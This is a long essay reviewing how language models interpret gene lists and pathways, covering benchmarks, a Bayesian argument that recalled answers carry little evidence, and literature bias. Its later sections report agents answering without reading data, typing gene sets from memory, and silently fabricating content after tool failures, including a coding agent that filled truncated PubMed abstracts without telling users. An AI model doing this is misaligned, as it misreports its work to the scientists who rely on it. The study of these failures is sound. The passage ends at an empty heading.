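In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave models an easier task. They asked each model to discuss the genes, give one name for their shared function, and provide a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the genes seemed unrelated, the model was to give a score of 0 and call them a "system of unrelated proteins". The first version, posted in September 2023, covered only GPT-4. The published version adds GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama 2 70b.

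The main test used 1,000 gene sets from the biological processes in GO. Two names can mean the same thing in different words, so Hu and colleagues used another language model, SapBERT, to score how close GPT-4's name for each set was in meaning to GO's name. They counted it as a close match if it was more similar to the correct GO name than to at least 95% of the 11,943 names in that part of GO.

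GPT-4 gave a close match for 60% of the gene sets and a broader concept for another 13%, for the total of 73% in the paper's abstract. It missed the remaining 27%. A typical broader answer was "lipid metabolism and trafficking" for a set whose GO name is "negative regulation of triglyceride catabolic process".

A name could count as a close match even if it fitted fairly loosely. For example, "DNA damage response and repair" passed easily as a name for "response to X-ray". The 5% cut-off covers about 600 of the 11,943 GO terms, so a name could pass while hundreds of other terms fitted it better. Some tolerance is reasonable because many GO terms are similar, but 60% is not the share of sets that GPT-4 identified exactly.

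The models also had an advantage on these sets. Joachimiak and colleagues point out that GO annotations are copied across the web, including into Wikipedia, gene databases and GitHub, and that models have almost certainly trained on them.

### How much a confidence score means

An experiment can produce a list of genes with nothing in common, and a useful model would identify such a list. Hu and colleagues tested for this ability with 100 GO sets. For each set, they made a mixed version, in which half the genes were random, and a fully random version.

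GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87% of the random lists and medium or high confidence to 96% of the real ones. The other four models were often confident about random genes. GPT-4 even compared well with ORA, which found at least one significant term for 27% of the random lists when Hu and colleagues ran it in g:Profiler. (In an earlier preprint, where Hu and colleagues used Enrichr, the figure was 15%.)

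ORA also found significant terms for nearly all the mixed lists, and Hu and colleagues describe it as less conservative than GPT-4. This comparison seems unfair because half the genes in each mixed list came from one GO term, so the overlap was real and a significant result was correct.

GPT-4o was less cautious than GPT-4 when given a modified version of the same prompt, which asked for up to five functions. In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,146 GO sets and replaced their genes with random ones in steps of 5%. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.75 for the intact sets and 0.69 when every gene was random. For the fully random version of one set, whose original genes organise the receiving side of a synapse, GPT-4o still proposed five functions with scores between 0.50 and 0.70.

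Tan and colleagues changed both the model and the prompt, so their results don't show which one made the difference. The prompt could easily matter. The prompt that *SoftGene* (2026) uses for comparison asks only for a label of three to five words, which leaves no obvious way to report that the genes are unrelated. Anyone who plans to rely on a confidence score can quickly check it by submitting some random gene lists to the same model with the same prompt.

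### Gene lists from real experiments

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 300 gene clusters from experiments that have no official names. Of these, 126 came from cells treated with drugs, 48 from virus infections and 126 from groups of proteins that bind to one another in cancer cells. GPT-4 named 135 of the clusters and gave zero confidence to the rest. ORA found significant GO terms for 229 of the 300.

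A significant term may cover only a few of a cluster's genes, or apply to thousands of genes outside it, so Hu and colleagues counted only names whose genes overlapped sufficiently with the cluster. With a Jaccard index of at least 0.1, GPT-4 named 42 clusters and ORA named 33. At 0.2, the numbers fell to 21 and 4. By this measure, GPT-4's names fit the clusters better than ORA's.

How much better depends on which genes count as supporting a name. For one cluster of 16 proteins, GPT-4 proposed "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes", which mark other proteins for destruction. Hu and colleagues count all 16 proteins as supporting this name, against eight for the nearest GO term, "protein ubiquitination". But four of the 16 are WNK proteins, which do not interact directly with the complexes, according to GPT-4's own explanation. ORA did not do well here either. Its most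 significant term was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because three of the five genes with that annotation happened to be in the cluster.

Hu and colleagues made a stronger claim in the April 2024 preprint, reporting that GPT-4 confidently named 97 of 260 clusters that enrichment analysis could not. However, they required a minimum overlap for the GO terms and none for GPT-4's names. The published version applies the same requirement to both and no longer includes the claim.

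Four scientists then checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's explanations of 20 clusters. They verified every fact in 354 sentences (88%). Another 15 put a gene in the wrong functional category, and 34 were speculation. A separate GPT-4 program added citations to the text, but 22% of the citations did not clearly support their statements, judging by the cited papers' titles and abstracts.

So most of what GPT-4 wrote about the genes was true. But a model can describe each gene correctly and still name a pathway that includes few of them.

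### Real pathways without enough genes

Ye (2026) tested for this problem in *PathGround*. A similarity score cannot distinguish an invented pathway from a real one unrelated to the gene list, since both names may sound close to the right answer. A database search easily catches an invented name, but to catch an unrelated real one, a reader has to check the pathway's members and see that the genes from the list aren't among them.

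PathGround is a program that makes four checks after the model has answered:

- **Existence.** Does the name match a pathway in KEGG or Reactome, allowing for small differences in wording?
- **Gene support.** Do enough of the input genes belong to that pathway?
- **Overclaiming.** Does the explanation describe the pathway as activated, inhibited or causal, when the list shows only that some genes belong to it?
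- **Stability.** Does the answer stay the same after a small change to the list, such as a new gene order?

The support check has an exact rule. Let *G* be the input list and *P* the pathway's members. The genes support the pathway if

|*G* ∩ *P*| ≥ 3, and either *p* ≤ 0.05 or |*G* ∩ *P*| / |*G*| ≥ 0.08.

At least three input genes must belong to the pathway. The overlap must also either pass the hypergeometric test or make up at least 8% of the list.

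Ye's lists have between 10 and 32 genes, so three genes are always more than 8% of the list, and the rule in this benchmark amounts to counting three genes. With a list of 300 genes, 8% would be 24 genes, and the p-value would matter much more.

Ye sampled 229 lists from the KEGG 2021 and Reactome 2022 libraries in Enrichr. Most (162) contain genes from a single pathway. In another 33, six of the 20 genes are random. Fourteen lists combine two pathways equally, and 14 are decoys, with 15 genes from a less prominent pathway and five from a famous one. The last six imitate an expression experiment by combining three related pathways with some random genes.

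GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had to name three to five pathways for each list without using tools. Ye ran the same checks on three other sources of pathway names: a random draw from the library, a small program that crudely imitates answering from memory with a stored list of 39 common pathway titles and some well-known genes, and ORA, which returned its five most significant pathways.

| Source of the names | Real pathway | Supported by the genes | Original pathway found |
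|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | 100% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Small recall program | 82.2% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 70.8% | 75.5% |
| ORA | 100% | 97.9% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 almost never invented a pathway, but about a quarter of its claims named a real pathway that the input genes did not support. Random contamination explains little of this, because the genes supported only 72.1% of its claims even on lists drawn from a single pathway. A lookup program with 39 titles came within about ten points of GPT-4.1.

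Most of the unsupported names were those of well-known pathways. Ubiquitin mediated proteolysis appeared 23 times, MAPK signalling 12 times and p53 signalling nine times. These pathways share genes with many others, so one or two familiar gene symbols are enough to make them seem relevant.

One decoy list, for example, contains 15 genes from the TCA cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to get energy from food, and a few from an immune signalling pathway, including IFNA8, STAT1 and SOCS5. GPT-4.1 named "Interferon Signaling" for this list. That pathway exists in Reactome, and a biologist who noticed IFNA8 and STAT1 might well have thought of it too, but only two genes on the list belong to it. Of the five pathways GPT-4.1 named, one had enough genes on the list. The model still found the main pathway for 13 of the 14 decoy lists, so the famous genes usually led it to add wrong names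 without displacing the right one.

Readers could not have spotted the unsupported claims from their tone. Ye's prompt asked for caution, and GPT-4.1 used careful wording, such as "involved in", in 93.8% of the unsupported claims and 91.2% of the supported ones. The overclaiming check detects only particular words, so it would miss a phrase like "plays a central role in".

The genes also supported more of the claims for lists from KEGG (79.4%) than for lists from Reactome (58.8%). GPT-4.1 tended to give short, KEGG-style names even when the genes came from a Reactome pathway, and the similarly named KEGG pathway often contains different genes.

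The support rate depends heavily on the three-gene minimum. It rises to 84.6% if the minimum is two genes and falls to 49.9% if it is five. But it stayed well below 96.7%, the share of names that were real, in all 48 combinations of thresholds that Ye tried.

The test's design gives better reasons for caution about the size of the gap. GPT-4.1 had to name at least three pathways even when all the genes came from one, which encourages padding. The lists are artificial and cleaner than real ones. The comparison also favors ORA, which searched the same library that Ye used to build the lists and score the answers. ORA's 97.9% confirms that the checks accept well-supported pathways, but it doesn't show how often ORA would be right about a real experiment.

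### Changing the order of the genes

The order of a plain gene list carries no information, so it should not affect the answer. Ye shuffled 60 of the lists and sent them to GPT-4.1 again. The average Jaccard index between the old and new answers was 0.68, and only 27% of the answers contained the same pathways as before. If each answer has five pathways and one changes, the index is 4/6, or 0.67, so shuffling typically replaced about one pathway in five.

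GPT-4.1 usually kept the main pathway and replaced a secondary one. In one decoy list built around apoptosis (programmed cell death), the shuffle replaced p53 signalling with the decoy, TNF signalling.

Deleting a fifth of the genes also gave an index of 0.68. ORA's answers changed just as much after that deletion, but this was appropriate because the deletion removed some of the evidence ORA uses. When Ye only shuffled the genes, ORA's answers did not change.

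Ye set GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but OpenAI's servers may still return different answers to the same request. Ye does not report rerunning the lists in their original order, which would separate this effect from that of shuffling. The 60 lists also include a high share of difficult ones. Whatever the cause, a user who asks again may get a different pathway. Sending the list several times in different orders will show which names recur, although a name can recur every time without support from the genes.

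### Newer models

None of these results comes from a model released in 2026. Ye calls testing several mainstream models the most important next step and has published the lists and the checking program so that others can run these tests.

*SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes somewhat newer models, but it tests facts about single genes instead of lists. GPT-5 scored 61.9 overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 57.0, slightly below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.4. Knowledge of genes therefore doesn't improve with every release. It would be a mistake to assume either that the rate of unsupported pathways in current models has fallen to a particular level or that it still matches GPT-4.1's 70.8%. Ye also suggests applying the checks to systems that consult databases while they answer, such as *GeneAgent*.

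### Letting the model propose and a test decide

A model's memory is more useful when its suggestions go through a statistical test. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing gene set overrepresentation analysis with large language models*, built a program called llm2geneset that works this way. It takes three steps:

1. The model reads the user's gene list and proposes some pathways.
2. In a separate request, the model sees only the name of one pathway and lists the genes that belong to it.
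3. Ordinary code runs ORA on the user's list with the gene sets from step 2.

Separating the steps hides the user's genes from the model in step 2, so it cannot fit the gene set to them. The proposal still comes from memory, but the overlap is computed and the pathway can fail the test.

Zhu and colleagues asked models to write 3,939 gene sets that already exist in GO and the pathway databases KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways, and the results were surprisingly good. Between 33% and 94% of the sets overlapped significantly with the curated versions, depending on the model and database. GPT-4o did best.

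Curators don't fully agree with each other either. Zhu and colleagues found 1,418 sets in the other three databases whose descriptions closely matched a GO term. Of these human-made sets, 70% overlapped significantly with their GO counterpart, compared with 69% of the sets GPT-4o produced from the same descriptions. GPT-4o's sets left out more of the GO genes than the human-made sets did, but a larger share of their genes were correct.

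llm2geneset was also better than the single prompt of Hu and colleagues at recovering the titles of known gene sets. The difference was clear when Zhu and colleagues merged two sets into one list. The single prompt often missed one of the two functions, even with a hint that there were two. The program beat ORA as well, but that comparison favoured it. ORA had to describe KEGG, Reactome and WikiPathways sets with GO terms, and the scoring rewarded words shared with the original titles.

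The p-values are corrected for too few tests. The model chooses which pathways to test after seeing the genes, and it naturally chooses ones that contain them. The program then corrects only for the pathways on that short list, not for the thousands that the model passed over. Removing uninteresting terms before the correction causes the same problem.

The user can narrow the choice further by describing the experiment. Zhu and colleagues analysed 30 genes that responded when they treated microglia, the brain's immune cells, with an experimental antibody. Without background information, the model proposed several pathways related to osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. When the prompt mentioned microglia and the antibody, "regulation of inflammatory responses" came out as significant, and the program no longer tested any osteoclast pathways. The new result is more plausible, but the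 user had already told the model what sort of result to expect.

In *Lomics*, Wong, Choo and colleagues (2024) give the model only the research question, not the gene list. Their program repeats the request several times and keeps the pathways the model suggests most often, 40 by default. If the question doesn't reveal the results, correcting for only 40 tests is legitimate, and running fewer tests makes real effects easier to detect. The team tried the program on heart muscle cells exposed to high and low doses of an mRNA vaccine. Three of the model's 40 pathways were significant, including one for cardiac fibrosis. With the standard KEGG library, the only significant pathway was steroid biosynthesis, which had a much smaller p-value and was not among the model's three. This is one experiment with no known correct answer, and it suggests running a tailored library alongside a standard one.

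Tan and colleagues test a model's proposals by comparing meanings, without using gene sets. Their program converts written descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then tests whether a proposed function is closer in meaning to the genes on the list than to other genes. This method, too, tests proposals against the list they came from, but Tan and colleagues checked how often it produces false positives. It accepted 83.2% of GPT-4o's proposals for intact GO sets, 43.2% when half the genes were random, and 6.4% when all of them were. GPT-4o's confidence barely changed across the same lists.

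## Why a remembered pathway is weak evidence

A recalled answer is often correct, but it would have been the same whatever happened in the experiment. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 °C is right whenever the room is at 20 °C, but you can't use it to find out the temperature.

### How much a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a pathway is enriched in the experiment, and *R* the event that the agent reports it. The probability of *H* before the report is the prior, P(*H*). After the report it becomes

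P(*H* | *R*) = P(*R* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*R* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*R* | not *H*) P(not *H*)].

The likelihood ratio, P(*R* | *H*) / P(*R* | not *H*), measures the strength of the evidence. It compares how often the agent reports the pathway when it is enriched with how often it does so when it isn't. Multiplying the prior odds of enrichment by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

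Suppose 400 laboratories each run an experiment, and the pathway is enriched in half of them. The prior is then one half. One agent always runs a test, which reports enrichment 90% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. Another always answers from memory and names the pathway 80% of the time either way. A third computes in half its runs and recalls in the rest. (These rates are only for illustration.)

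| Agent | Reports among the 200 enriched cases | Reports among the 200 others | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always computes | 180 | 10 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Always recalls | 160 | 160 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Computes in half its runs | 170 | 85 | 2 | 0.67 |

The third agent's result is below the midpoint between 0.50 and 0.95, about 0.72, because the recalling runs name the pathway more often. Of the agent's 255 reports, 160 come from memory and 95 from a test. A reader who knew which runs had computed their answers could trust those at 0.95 and ignore the others.

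Running a test helps only if the test is sound. If a wrong background raised the false positive rate from 5% to 45%, the first agent's likelihood ratio would also fall to 2, and its reports would be no better evidence than the third agent's.

The prior is rarely one half. Suppose 80% of comparable virus infections switch on the interferon genes. A recalled report of interferon signalling then leaves the probability at 0.8. The answer is probably right, but a virologist already knew that. A reader from another field learns something useful, but only about virus infections in general. This reader may mistake the report for a test result and multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 18, which gives a probability of 0.99 but counts the same background knowledge twice.

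In the other 20% of infections, the interferon genes do not respond. These are the unexpected results, and an agent that always reports an interferon response gets all of them wrong.

An agent that ignores the data has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. A model that reads a pasted gene list responds to the genes, so its ratio is probably higher. But GPT-4.1 named unsupported pathways from such lists, which suggests that the ratio can still be far below that of a proper test.

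### Well-known genes come to mind first

The literature covers biology unevenly, so a recalled answer isn't a fair guide to what to expect. Dunham (2018), in *Human genes*, compares research on the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes to the street light effect, the habit of searching where the light is good. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* cites a 2011 study by Edwards and colleagues, who noted that researchers had for decades favoured the same few kinases, enzymes that control other proteins by attaching phosphate to them.

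Modern experiments measure thousands of genes at once, but they have not corrected this imbalance. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that experiments regularly detect obscure genes, but researchers drop them in favour of familiar ones between finishing the experiment and reporting the results. Later studies that cite the experiment also neglect these genes. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, likewise found that researchers concentrate on richly annotated genes instead of those with the strongest molecular data.

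Language models learn from what researchers wrote. If an experiment found 300 genes and the abstract named the five most familiar, the model mostly learns about those five. Its predictions therefore reflect what researchers chose to discuss, which is a skewed sample of what their experiments found.

Several tests show the same skew toward well-studied genes in the models' answers. *SciHorizon-GENE* reports substantially higher accuracy on heavily studied genes than on little-studied ones. This may be partly because well-known genes often have meaningful names, while many obscure ones have only alphanumeric codes, which give a model nothing to guess from.

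*Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) covers a related task, ranking the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. The models tended to rank a gene higher if it had more entries in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their medical effects. This may be partly reasonable, since a gene with many entries may well cause disease more often.

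The results in *Assessing the Utility of Large Language Models for Phenotype-Driven Gene Prioritization* (2024) are harder to defend. Six of the ten genes that GPT-4 suggested most often were not the diagnosed gene for any patient in the data. With one of the prompts, GPT-4 never suggested 104 of the 165 diagnosed genes. Models newer than GPT-4 can surely recall more genes, but they are still trained on the same uneven literature.

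Tests outside biology help explain the cause. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses OLMo, a model whose entire training text is public, so researchers could count how often that text mentions each person, place or thing. Models' judgments of popularity followed these counts more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views, and the effect was strongest in the larger models.

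Recall is least reliable for tissue-specific biology. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* reports that understudied genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, less active, and active in fewer tissues. A process that occurs in only one cell type is therefore likely to involve genes with few papers about them, and a model will tend to name a general process such as inflammation instead. A model also cannot recall findings that were unpublished when its training ended.

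Enrichment analysis shares this bias, because its gene sets come from the same literature. In *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020) found that many genes implicated in cancer are poorly studied, and that any analysis based only on annotations will probably miss them. They found no evidence that the number of papers about a gene tracks any objective measure of its importance. But a statistical test treats every gene set in the library the same way, so an obscure pathway with a strong overlap ranks above a famous one with a weak overlap. A model answering from memory may leave out the obscure pathway entirely.

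### Why agreement between runs proves little

Users often run an agent several times and trust the answer that recurs. If ten runs all recall interferon signalling, they agree because they share parameters, and the likelihood ratio for all ten together is still 1. Repeating the same prompt also repeats any effect of its layout. In the rare-disease rankings, genes near the end of the list received worse ranks, and this would happen again in every run that used the same order.

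Asking a different model is a better check, but not an independent one, because models from different developers can make the same mistake for the same reason. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes tests of 22 models on multiple-choice questions, some with a little-known right answer and a famous wrong one. The models systematically chose famous wrong answers, and a method for correcting this bias raised the accuracy of all 22.

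Repeating a computed answer is not replication either, because replication needs new samples. Ten runs of the same test on the same file should agree, which is a useful check on the code, but they provide only one experiment's worth of evidence. If two independent experiments each gave a positive result from the test in the table, the likelihood ratios would multiply to 18 × 18 = 324, and the probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.997.

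### The case for using prior knowledge

A biologist could fairly object that experts also rely on memory. An immunologist who sees ISG15 and IFIT1 near the top of a list thinks of interferon before running any test, and biologists don't generally consider this a fault. An agent would also interpret gene lists less well if it ignored the literature.

Bayes' rule supports this objection because it requires a prior, and that prior needs a source. A positive result from the test in the table raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.95, but one of 0.01 only to 0.15. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, ORA linked cancer proteins to pancreatic juice. Anyone familiar with those proteins would rightly have doubted that result, though there was nothing suspicious about its p-value.

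Prior knowledge also helps an analyst notice mistakes. If samples labelled as male show no Y chromosome activity, the labels are probably wrong. If the interferon response appears unchanged in a virus infection, the gene set library may be out of date. Prior knowledge also helps an analyst decide which of thousands of pathways to pursue with a limited budget for follow-up experiments.

The strongest evidence for this side comes from problems that experts failed to solve by analysis. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) introduced a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological datasets, such as which gene the researchers disabled in the treated samples or which virus infected a patient. Each answer rests on facts about the samples that were established separately, for example by a laboratory test for the virus, so it does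 not depend on one scientist's interpretation. Each question's author also had to show that the data contain the necessary signal.

Up to five experts tried each question. Anthropic calls a question human-solvable if at least one expert solved it, and 76 questions met that standard. After Anthropic removed four faulty questions, 23 remained that no expert had solved, and these form the human-difficult set.

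The agents worked in a sandbox with analysis software and access to biological databases. Anthropic's researchers read the records of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its stored knowledge had helped with some of the difficult questions. Claude combined what it already knew about biological mechanisms with analysis of the files, where a human expert would have had to combine several databases or pool the results of many studies. It also recognised some patterns and sequences directly, while the experts had used an algorithm or a database.

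Prior knowledge did not always help. Anthropic also describes a human-solvable question on which prior knowledge led Claude to the wrong answer. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

#### Reliable and lucky solutions

Claude Mythos Preview analysed how consistently the models solved each question across five attempts. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five attempts. Of the difficult questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% that often and another 44% only once or twice. For Sonnet 4.6, the share solved in four or five attempts fell from 75% to 22%. With only 23 difficult questions, a few could change these percentages considerably, but the drop is large for both models.

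In a benchmark, one success in five attempts earns partial credit. A scientist with a new dataset has no answer key and cannot tell which of five different answers is correct. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a model with a stable memory of the wrong answer would repeat it in all five attempts.

#### The latest scores

Scores have risen quickly since April. The table combines the launch results, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, with results from Anthropic's September system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

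| Model | Results published | Human-solvable | Human-difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 | 36.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 86.1% | 28.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 90.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 91.4% | 51.8% |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives that model 87.1% and 43.5%.

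Part of the rise comes from a change in the questions. In July, after outside feedback, Anthropic removed three human-solvable and six human-difficult questions, which left 73 and 17. If Mythos Preview had failed all six of the removed difficult questions, its score on the remaining 17 would have been about 40% instead of 29.6%. Opus 5 is well ahead of even that generous estimate.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) is a leaderboard that combines the two sets. On 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 81.1% and GPT-6.1 Sol was second with 79.6%. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 tied for third with 79.3%. Each score averages three runs of 90 questions, so the gap between first and second is four answers out of 270. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. In the final messages from failed attempts, it found that models overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead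 of admitting uncertainty.

BioMysteryBench scores only the final answer, so it can't show how much of this success depends on memory. But its questions leave little room for pure recall, because it removes the descriptions of the samples. A model can hardly answer from memory which of several unlabelled samples came from someone's mother.

### Keeping the expectation separate from the test

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When Claude recognises a sequence in a file, it uses memory to interpret an observation. A different file would have led to a different answer, so the likelihood ratio is well above 1. An agent that never opens the file may know just as much biology, but its answer doesn't depend on the experiment's data. The objection is therefore to using memory in place of the test, and an agent can still draw on what it knows before and after running it.

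Before the test, prior knowledge can suggest which pathways to examine. The agent should write these expectations down before it sees the results, or correct for multiple testing across the whole library. After the test, prior knowledge can help the agent interpret a significant pathway and judge whether an error could have produced it.

A report should label which statements come from the literature and which come from the data. For the infected lung cells, it could read: "Based on the literature, we expected interferon signalling. In these data, 24 of the 60 interferon genes rose, against 1.5 expected by chance." If the virus stock had gone bad, the first sentence would stay the same and the second would give 2 of 60. The reader could then see that the data did not support the expectation.

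A surprising pathway deserves a low prior if it contradicts well-established biology, but not if literature bias has merely made it rare in the model's training data. An agent can easily confuse the two cases. If a sound test supports an unfamiliar pathway, the reader should have a specific reason to doubt it before setting it aside.

Labels can also be unreliable because the agent writes them. It may describe a recalled pathway as a finding, or run a test and then report what it expected anyway. A more direct check is to change the data and see whether the answer changes, which is the idea behind evidence-grounded accuracy.

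## How memory enters an analysis that has data and tools

Even with the expression data, working software and access to gene set databases, an agent can take part of its answer from memory. This can happen before it opens the data file, while it writes the code, when a database call goes wrong, after a test gives an unexpected result, or in the final write-up. Each case leaves different signs in the log, which records the agent's actions and the output it received.

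Most of the available figures come from tasks other than enrichment analysis. They show that agents do these things, but not how often they would do them with a list of genes.

### Answering without opening the data

In the simplest case, the log contains no command that loads the data file. The agent may list the folder's contents or look at the column names, but it never reads the measurements.

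*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures how often models skip a tool they need. It has 750 questions that require a tool, from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned an invented value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory would be wrong. The 19 models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the questions. These were single questions, though, and the need for a tool is more obvious when a user supplies a file and asks for an analysis.

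*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tests agents on work much closer to enrichment analysis. Its 97 long tasks, 66 of which involve gene expression data, are built from published biology studies and divided into 662 steps. The paper examines the failed attempts at 150 of these steps. One recurring failure was an agent writing its whole answer from memory. Made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the causes of failure that an AI judge assigned for Grok 4.3, and at most 7% for every other model. Far more often, an agent did the analysis but returned too many or too few results.

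These figures cover only failed attempts, so they leave out remembered answers that were correct. They also show the limits of short tests, since Grok 4.3 skipped tools least often in Soni's benchmark but fabricated the most output in the long biology tasks.

An agent can also run code without using the data. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. One task required the agent to learn to solve equations from a set of training examples. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one equation, so the agent wrote a script that evaluated that formula, and got an error close to zero without reading the examples. The agent took this answer from the instructions, but a file named "interferon_treated_vs_control" could similarly prompt an agent to recall a pathway from memory. The log would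 then contain a script and its output, but no line that loaded the measurements.

### Typing a gene set from memory

An agent should get a pathway's members from a database or a file, but it can also type ISG15, IFIT1, MX1 and other interferon genes into its code from memory. It then runs a proper test on the real data with that list. In the log, the gene symbols appear in the script with no download, file or library release as their source.

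This is easy to miss because the agent computes almost everything else. The selected genes and the background come from the data, and the p-value comes from a real statistical test. Editing the data would probably change the answer, so a check that relies on edited data could miss the problem.

Replacing a curated gene set with a remembered one can make a result that isn't significant look very strong. In the earlier example of infected lung cells, 300 of the 12,000 measured genes rose. Suppose the infection was weak, and only four of the 60 genes in the curated interferon set were among those 300. We would expect 1.5 by chance, and the hypergeometric test gives *p* = 0.06. Now suppose the agent instead types in 15 well-known interferon genes, including all four that rose. We would expect only 0.4 by chance, so with the same experimental data *p* falls to 0.0004.

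The agent could include all four with only a little luck. It has often seen the list of genes that rose before it writes the gene set, and it can easily favour names from that list. The llm2geneset program hides the user's genes from the model at this stage, but an ordinary agent session does not. Missing or wrong members can also cause the opposite error by hiding a real enrichment.

Agents plausibly type gene sets from memory, but this is unconfirmed, and nobody appears to have measured how often it happens. It is worth looking for because models can write passable gene sets, an ability that both llm2geneset and the software of Wong and colleagues rely on. An agent may also have no easy alternative. Shaked and Nagisetty, for example, ran their agents without network access, so the agents could not download a missing gene set library.

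The accuracy of gene sets that a model types from memory probably varies widely between pathways. *Comparative Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models for Extracting Molecular Interactions* (2023) describes a test in which models named ten genes for each of several KEGG pathways linked to low-dose radiation. The five best models all got ten out of ten for some pathways, including one for a type of synapse, but no model succeeded on certain others. Current models surely do better than those from 2023, but a user still cannot tell from a typed list whether the pathway is one the model recalls well.

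### Filling the gap after a database fails

A database call can fail with an error, or it can return only part of the data without warning. The agent can then report the problem, look for another source, or fill the gap with remembered or invented content without saying so. This last response is called silent fallback. It appears in the log as an error or a suspiciously short result, followed by complete-looking content that no tool returned.

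In *Agents for Everyone*, Carbon, Moxon and colleagues (2026) describe a clear case from a workshop they ran for Gene Ontology curators. The 37 participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In one exercise, the agent had to add abstracts to a table of annotations that gave the reference number of each supporting paper. The organisers expected it to look up the abstracts in PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers.

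Many participants noticed that the abstracts sounded plausible but were not the real ones. The organisers later found in the logs that the connection to PubMed had sometimes failed at the start of a session. The agent had then switched to another service, which returned truncated text, and the agent filled in the rest from its training data without telling the users. The organisers had left out automatic checks of the agent's output because they thought access to PubMed would be enough.

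They do not report how many sessions this affected. Professional curators, who could compare an abstract with the real paper, caught the problem. A few wrong genes in a pathway of 200 would be much harder to spot.

#### Partial data is worse than no data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests how agents respond to tool failures. Its 30 tasks required several steps with real files, small databases and a local web server. The researchers made one tool fail at a chosen point, using nine kinds of fault. Four agents, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, completed 2,100 runs with a fault.

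An AI judge compared each final answer with the known correct answer. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
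| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Agents fabricated more than twice as often in runs with the partial-data fault as in runs where permission was denied. The true gap may be larger, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 partial-data runs.

The faults also affected different tools and tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in which the same tool failed at the same point and only what it returned changed. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial.

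Unlike a denial, half a table can be mistaken for complete data. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales file, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts faulty data at once and builds on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

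Two more experiments support this explanation. Preventing the agents from writing out their reasoning between steps raised overall fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, presumably because they had less chance to notice that something was wrong. Telling the agents never to invent a value lowered overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. With partial data, however, the rate stayed about the same (38% before and 40% after), as expected if the agents thought their data were complete and didn't realize they were inventing anything.

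The revenue figure came from the rows the agent received, not from its memory. The experiment therefore measures how often agents hide or miss a tool failure, and only some of those cases would involve recall. An agent doing enrichment analysis has more opportunity for recall because it may already know much of the missing data. If a database returns the first 100 genes of a 200-gene pathway, the agent can test the incomplete set or add the other genes from memory, and either way it gets a p-value for a gene set that no curator compiled.

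Ordinary scoring does little to discourage agents from inventing values. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that many benchmarks check only the final answer, so a wrong invented value gets the same score as an honest report of failure.

#### How biological databases lose information

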